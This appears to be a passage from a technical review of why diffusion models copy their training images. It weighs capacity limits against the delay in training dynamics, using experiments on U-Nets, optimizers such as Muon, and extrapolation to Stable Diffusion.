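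These pure forms of the explanations are easier to refute than the versions people hold. Bonnaire and colleagues defend the dynamical account but also accept that a network cannot copy a dataset larger than a threshold, n*(p). If a very long run produced no copies, they could reply that the dataset was above the threshold. If a run did produce copies, someone who favours a capacity limit could reply that the threshold must be higher than assumed. Either reply is fair only if the experimenter estimated n*(p) beforehand, by a method that does not depend on training time.

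### The run on 32,768 faces

One published run goes slightly past the point where the dynamical account puts the start of copying. For a set of 32,768 faces, the 300n rule of Bonnaire and colleagues gives

300 × 32,768 ≈ 9.8 million steps

They trained their 4-million-parameter U-Net on that set for 11 million steps, 12% longer, and its two losses still stayed close together.

A capacity limit explains this easily. The dataset has about eight pixel values per parameter, so it could be above n*(p), in which case the two losses would stay close however long training lasted. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how much random information Transformers can store and finds about 0.785 bits per parameter. If that figure carried over to the U-Net, the network could store roughly 3.1 million bits, or 96 bits per face. An uncompressed face takes 8,192 bits, but a network that has learned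 what faces look like needs far fewer to identify a particular one, so 96 may or may not be enough.

The run is harder to explain with the dynamical account. In these networks the losses normally separate well before copying starts, so by 11 million steps the gap should have been easy to see. The absence of copies would not be a problem, because 300 is a rounded figure. When Favero and colleagues extrapolated their own rule from 2,048 images to 16,384, the prediction was accurate only to within 12%, which is as large as the margin in this run.

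One possible reply is that the delay grows faster than n as the dataset approaches the network's capacity, as it does in the random-features model. Another is that a gap between training and test loss opened at noise levels that Bonnaire and colleagues did not measure. They tracked the losses only at t = 0.01, where the noise standard deviation is 0.14. Dodson and colleagues found that copying in their CIFAR-10 networks depended on noise levels between 0.14 and 8.4. If the two groups scaled their pixels alike, t = 0.01 is at the bottom of that range, and the network could have begun to overfit at higher noise levels with little effect on the measured losses.

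Structural bias explains little about this run, since the same U-Net design copied the smaller training sets. The run counts somewhat against a delay strictly proportional to n, but it fits a hard threshold and a lengthening delay equally well. It would have been much more informative if the model had produced copies, because that would have ruled out a capacity limit at eight pixel values per parameter.

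### Training far past the predicted onset

The obvious next step is to train longer. Bonnaire and colleagues needed about 50 hours on two GPUs for 2 million steps, so training on 32,768 faces for three times the predicted onset time of memorization would take about a month. That is a lot of computing for an academic group, but it is feasible.

A version that needs less compute would train networks of all three widths on 8,192 faces. The 300n rule and its counterparts for the other widths give these predictions.

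| Parameters | Pixel values per parameter | Predicted start of copying | Multiple reached after 25 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.4 | 4.9 million steps | 5 |
| 4 million | 2.1 | 2.5 million steps | 10 |
| 16 million | 0.5 | 1.2 million steps | 20 |

The smallest network has the same ratio of pixel values to parameters as the network in the 11-million-step run. If it copied its training data after about 5 million steps, a capacity limit could not explain the earlier result. If only the two larger networks did, that would favour a threshold that changes with p.

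A training run that produces copies proves that the network can copy that dataset, but a run that produces none may have been too short. The random-features model gives a twelvefold delay for a network with twice as many features as training examples, so training for five times the predicted onset time would not rule out later copying.

The step size is another confound. Wu and colleagues argue that training with large steps cannot settle into the narrow minimum at the empirical score, so a network might never copy its training data even if it is large enough to do so. To test for this, the experimenter should lower the learning rate late in the run. If copies then appear, the step size was preventing them. The experimenter should also measure the losses at several noise levels and count copies directly, because a network can overfit without copying.

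A related design keeps n and p fixed and varies only τ. Bonnaire and colleagues came close to this when they measured the boundary between copying and novelty at three stopping times. Under the pure dynamical account, this boundary rises indefinitely along the line n = τ/300, which gives about 36,700 faces at 11 million steps. Under a capacity limit, it rises at first and then flattens. All three measurements lie early on the curve, where both accounts imply a rise. To separate the accounts, an experiment would have to follow the boundary until it either falls clearly below the line or passes any plausible n*(p).

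Few groups have attempted runs of this kind, partly because suitable settings are hard to find. Marion and Wu report that it was "nontrivial" to find one that gave reasonable image quality and eventual memorization on an affordable budget. A network trained on very few images soon copies them but generates poor new images, while one trained on a large dataset generates good images but never starts copying.

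### Measuring capacity without waiting

A direct test of capacity would ask whether any setting of the network's parameters gives the empirical score, regardless of how long training takes to find it. The natural idea is to compute the memorizing denoiser, call it D*, and train the network to match its output. This turns out to be almost the same experiment as ordinary training. For any denoiser D and any noise level,

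L(D; σ) = L(D*; σ) + E ‖D(x) − D*(x)‖²

where the average runs over noisy versions of the training images. The identity holds because D*(x) is the average of the clean images that could have produced x. Ordinary training therefore already minimizes the distance to D*. Using D*(x) as the target instead of the clean image leaves the average gradient unchanged and only removes some randomness. At low noise there is hardly any randomness to remove, because D*(x) is practically identical to the clean image. The slow directions would stay just as slow.

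The identity does make it possible to measure a network's distance from the empirical score. This distance is the network's loss minus L(D*; σ), which can be computed from the training set. Zhang and colleagues showed that the loss of networks trained on small datasets falls to L(D*; σ). In their study of double descent, Urfin and colleagues measured the same distance with fresh noise on the training images, for U-Nets of 29,000 to 240 million parameters. A network whose loss reaches L(D*; σ) has enough capacity to fit the empirical score, but if the loss is still higher after 2 million steps, the network may be too small or may just be learning slowly.

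The measurement should focus on the middle of the noise range, because Dodson and colleagues found that a network can copy its training set while remaining far from D* at low noise. It should also allow for partial copying, since a network that cannot store the whole dataset may still store much of it.

An experimenter could get around the slowness by using any training method that produces a network that copies, since a single set of parameters that copies n images proves that the network can. Gu and colleagues came close by giving each CIFAR-10 image its own label, but their network could look the images up by label. One could continue that run while withholding the label from a growing share of the inputs. If the network still copied without labels, it would have the capacity both to store the images and to work out which one a noisy input came from. One could also train on a small set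 until the network copies it, then add more images and repeat until the network no longer copies them.

Another option is to adapt the method that produced the figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, which trains a network on random labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network can only get them right by storing them. A diffusion model could similarly be trained on images with no structure in common. Photographs share a lot of structure and take fewer bits to store, so this would underestimate n*(p) for real data. But the estimate would be made before the main experiment and independently of τ_mem, as a fair test requires.

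If a network copied a dataset larger than the threshold estimated in this way, that would count against the capacity account. The evidence would count against the dynamical account at any dataset size where even the fastest method of fitting, like all the others, left the network far above the floor, because the stopping time would not matter there.

### Speeding up the slow directions

If copying comes late because training learns some directions slowly, then a method that learns them faster should make copying start earlier on the same network and data. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) tested this in *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models* by comparing three optimizers on a U-Net with 6.5 million parameters. They kept the training images, the initial parameters, the order of the images and the noise the same. One of the optimizers, Muon, rescales the update to each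 weight matrix so that all its directions have about the same size, which mostly helps directions with small gradients.

The table lists the step at which FID reached a fixed target and the step at which copies reached 5% of the generated images, averaged over five runs. The runs lasted 200,000 steps for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 400,000 steps for 10,000 images.

| Optimizer | Good images, n = 2,000 | 5% copies, n = 2,000 | Good images, n = 10,000 | 5% copies, n = 10,000 |
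|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 16,000 | Not reached | 18,000 | Not reached |
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 14,000 | 124,000 | 14,000 | Not reached |
| Muon | 8,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 96,000 |

A capacity limit cannot be the whole reason why the SGD and AdamW runs on 10,000 images stayed below 5% copies, because the same network was producing 12% copies after 120,000 steps under Muon. Capacity could still matter, since the set has 30.7 million pixel values, almost five per parameter, and a network that had stored only part of the set could also produce 12% copies. The proportional rule implies the AdamW result, because five times 124,000 is 620,000 steps, well beyond the end of the run.

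Muon also reached good images in fewer steps than AdamW, so some of the change comes from faster training overall. But the gap between good images and copying still shrank proportionally. With 2,000 images, AdamW took about nine times as many steps to reach 5% copies as to reach good images, and Muon took 3.5 times as many.

Changing the optimizer could also lead to a different kind of solution, and comparing separate runs cannot rule this out. Wang, Wang and Cai partly addressed this with a control experiment, in which they trained with Muon until the images were good and then switched to ordinary momentum updates in the same run. After 60,000 steps, 2.5% of the images were copies, compared with 16.1% for the network that stayed on Muon. The two networks had identical parameters at the switch, so the difference comes from how training continued.

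Dataset size also had a weaker effect under Muon, where five times as many images delayed copying by a factor of only 3.4. Wang, Wang and Cai explain this with a random-features model. Under gradient flow, the time to learn a direction depends on its eigenvalue, which shrinks as 1/n. Under an idealized version of Muon, the weights move at a constant speed in every direction, so the time depends on the distance. If the total squared distance they must move to fit the individual examples is proportional to n and spread evenly over r directions, they move a distance proportional to √(n/r) in each direction. With r fixed, doubling the dataset then delays copying by only 41%. In their simulations, which measure how much of the example-specific part of the score the network has learned, the delay grew roughly as n^0.2 in 64 dimensions and n^0.6 in 16. Under gradient flow it grew as n.

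They also calculated that if an optimizer equalizes the learning speeds exactly, the weights move in a straight line from zero to the empirical score and cover half the distance after a time of log 2, whatever the size of the dataset. In simulations with 64 or fewer training examples, these networks never reached the target quality. Without a difference in speeds, there was no early phase in which the network had learned the distribution but not yet the examples. This strongly supports the dynamical account within the model, though a U-Net's features also change during training.

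Urfin and colleagues made the opposite change in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, removing the slow directions instead of speeding them up. They began with the kernel of a very wide convolutional network and sorted its directions on noisy CelebA faces from fastest to slowest. They then built denoisers from only the first r directions. With small r, the images were new but blurred. With larger r they became sharper while remaining new, and with all the directions every image reproduced a training face. The value of r at which copying began was proportional to n, and the value at which images became good hardly depended on it. (They started the sampler from noise used in training, which makes copying more likely.)

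In one experiment, a U-Net of ordinary width was trained on 256 faces with a penalty on large weights, whose strength was kept equal to the n-th largest eigenvalue as training went on. The network made no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas without the penalty about half the images were copies. The test loss was no worse with the penalty. This ties copying to the slow directions, but it does not test the effect of time, because the penalty changes where training ends as well as how fast it goes. With a penalty of strength γ, a direction with eigenvalue λ never gets further than λ/(λ + γ) of the way to the value it would reach without the penalty, so every direction beyond the n-th stops at half or less.

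### Matching networks on size and speed

A test of structural bias has to change the structure and hold everything else fixed, which is hard because even a change of width alters the speed of learning. In the grammar experiments of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, a network of width 4,096 copied more than 95% of the time within 4,000 passes through the data, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10% after 100,000. A comparison at 4,000 passes would seem to give clear evidence of a capacity threshold. At 100,000 passes the narrow network's copying rate was still rising, though more slowly than the wide network's ever had. The experiment does not show whether it would have caught up.

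Two structures with equal parameter counts can differ as much as these two widths. An experimenter would therefore have to match learning speeds too. The kernel that Urfin and colleagues computed offers a way to do it. Its entry for two inputs is

K(x, y) = ∇s(x) · ∇s(y)

where ∇s is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The eigenvalues of this kernel on the noisy training images determine how quickly gradient descent learns each direction, at any width. One could choose learning rates so that the slow eigenvalues of two networks give the same predicted τ_mem. The match would not last without correction, because Urfin and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their U-Net shifted during training, though the gap between the fast and slow groups remained.

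Comparing the networks at equal training loss, instead of after equal numbers of steps, avoids some of this work, but architecture can only make a difference while the loss is well above its minimum. The loss exceeds that minimum by the network's distance from the memorizing denoiser, so two networks at the minimum compute the same function whatever their architecture. Above the minimum, two networks with the same loss can distribute their errors differently. One might have stored half the training images exactly and handle the rest badly, while the other blurs all of them a little. The first would produce many copies and the second none. The losses would also have to match at each noise level, since two networks with the same total loss could still differ greatly at intermediate noise levels.

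If, after this matching, a convolutional network and a transformer copied equally often and made the same new images from the same starting noise, structural bias would be unimportant for networks of that kind. If one copied and the other did not, structure would have an effect beyond its influence on learning speed. Of the experiments covered so far, Levine and Weiss's comparison of U-Nets with three and four pooling layers is closest to this design, but their networks probably differed in both size and learning speed.

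### How far the explanations overlap

One objection to separating the explanations is that architecture and training time are not fully independent. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed set by the kernel, which depends on the architecture and the data. The delay before copying is therefore as much a property of the network as the network's size is. Favero and colleagues' exponent ν, for example, differs between kinds of network.

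Capacity and memorization speed are also linked. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* plots the time Transformers need to memorize datasets of various sizes against the share of each network's capacity the data would fill. The results for all the datasets fall roughly on one curve, which an exponential fits well. A larger network memorizes the same data faster because the data fill less of it. The experiments did not use diffusion models, and the curve is an empirical fit without a derivation. But the random-features model behaves similarly, since at vanishing noise its time to overfit goes to infinity at p = n, so the capacity threshold is the point where τ_mem becomes infinite.

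On this view, each combination of network, dataset and optimizer has one memorization time. That time is infinite if a capacity limit prevents memorization, and finite but longer than the training run if early stopping prevents it. The kernel experiment by Urfin and colleagues is consistent with this view, because the network and the data fix the order in which training learns the directions, and the stopping time determines how many it learns.

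The objection is right that "architecture or training?" is a poor question to ask about a single model, but it would be wrong to conclude that everything depends only on the architecture. Wang, Wang and Cai changed the time at which copying began by a factor of more than four without changing the network, so the architecture determines the learning speeds only for a given optimizer. Whether the memorization time is infinite or just long also matters in practice, because a developer can train past a long one.

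Three separate questions remain despite the objection. The first is whether the network could copy its training set, which depends on its size and structure and requires a direct test of capacity. The second is whether it would copy if training continued, and after how long. This depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the data as well as the network, and can be tested with long training runs and different optimizers. The third is what the model generates before it copies, which can't be determined from a capacity threshold or a memorization time.

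Stable Diffusion illustrates why the first two need separate answers. With 890 million parameters and 0.785 bits for each, it could store about 700 million bits, or a little over 4 bits for each of 160 million training images. Even ten times that capacity would be far too small to hold a recognizable copy of every photograph. Its training also stopped long before the estimated τ_mem of a typical image. Either limit alone would therefore probably prevent the model from copying most of its training images, so neither can be singled out as the real reason. The distinction does matter for the minority of images that the model could store, such as duplicates, because only early stopping can keep the model from memorizing them.

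Separate experiments are needed to find out what a model generates before it starts copying. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* suggests one. It attributes new images to the network's tendency to smooth the weights in the memorizing denoiser, so that several nearby training images share weight that would otherwise go to the nearest one. It builds this smoothing into the training target by dividing the exponents in the weights by a temperature T. In the dataset of two numbers, +1 and −1, this changes tanh(x/σ²) to tanh(x/(Tσ²)). For the input 0.2 at σ = 0.3, the memorizing denoiser returns 0.98. With T = 10 it returns 0.22, close to the population value of 0.18. In experiments on several datasets, raising the temperature reduced copying and kept image quality high.

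One could train a network on a smoothed target to the end and compare its images with those of an ordinary network stopped early. If the two networks produced matching images from the same starting noise, smoothing would account for most of what the ordinary network contributes. If the ordinary network made more coherent images, its structure or learned features must supply something that averaging nearby training images does not.

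### Whether the first puzzle is solved

Marion and Wu think early stopping is most of the answer for large-scale applications, and they want research to move on to what models learn before they start copying their training data. They reject explanations that assume the network has reached the minimum of its training loss, partly because standard networks "do have the capacity to memorize the training data".

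There is a good case for early stopping as the explanation. In nearly every experiment, on images and on text, the delay before copying grew roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, n. Changing the optimizer also shifted the start of copying in the direction this explanation implies. The small number of passes through the data may be enough to explain why an ordinary training run on millions of images produces few copies.

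The early-stopping explanation depends on extrapolating a long way. The largest datasets on which copying began in these studies had between 10,000 and 20,000 images, while Stable Diffusion's had 160 million, about 10,000 times as many. Marion and Wu call it a conjecture that most practical datasets are large enough to put τ_mem beyond any reasonable training budget. Their claim about capacity holds for the small datasets in their experiments, where the default network had about 15 parameters for each pixel value, but hardly for Stable Diffusion, which had fewer than six parameters per image. There, a capacity limit probably applies to most of the data as well, and early stopping is at most half of the explanation.

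The proportional rule also depends on the optimizer. Wang, Wang and Cai found that with Muon the delay grew more slowly than n between 2,000 and 10,000 images. Two dataset sizes are too few to determine the exponent, but if the same scaling held up to 160 million images, copying would begin about ten times sooner than the proportional rule predicts from the same starting point. A developer who switched to a faster optimizer could lose much of the safety margin without training for more steps.

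Public models also copy some images far sooner than the rule predicts, probably in large part because of captions. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about which cases Marion and Wu's answer covers. It is convincing for a typical, uncaptioned image in a large dataset, but it doesn't yet give a developer a reliable stopping time for a model trained with captions, or for one further trained on a few thousand private photographs.
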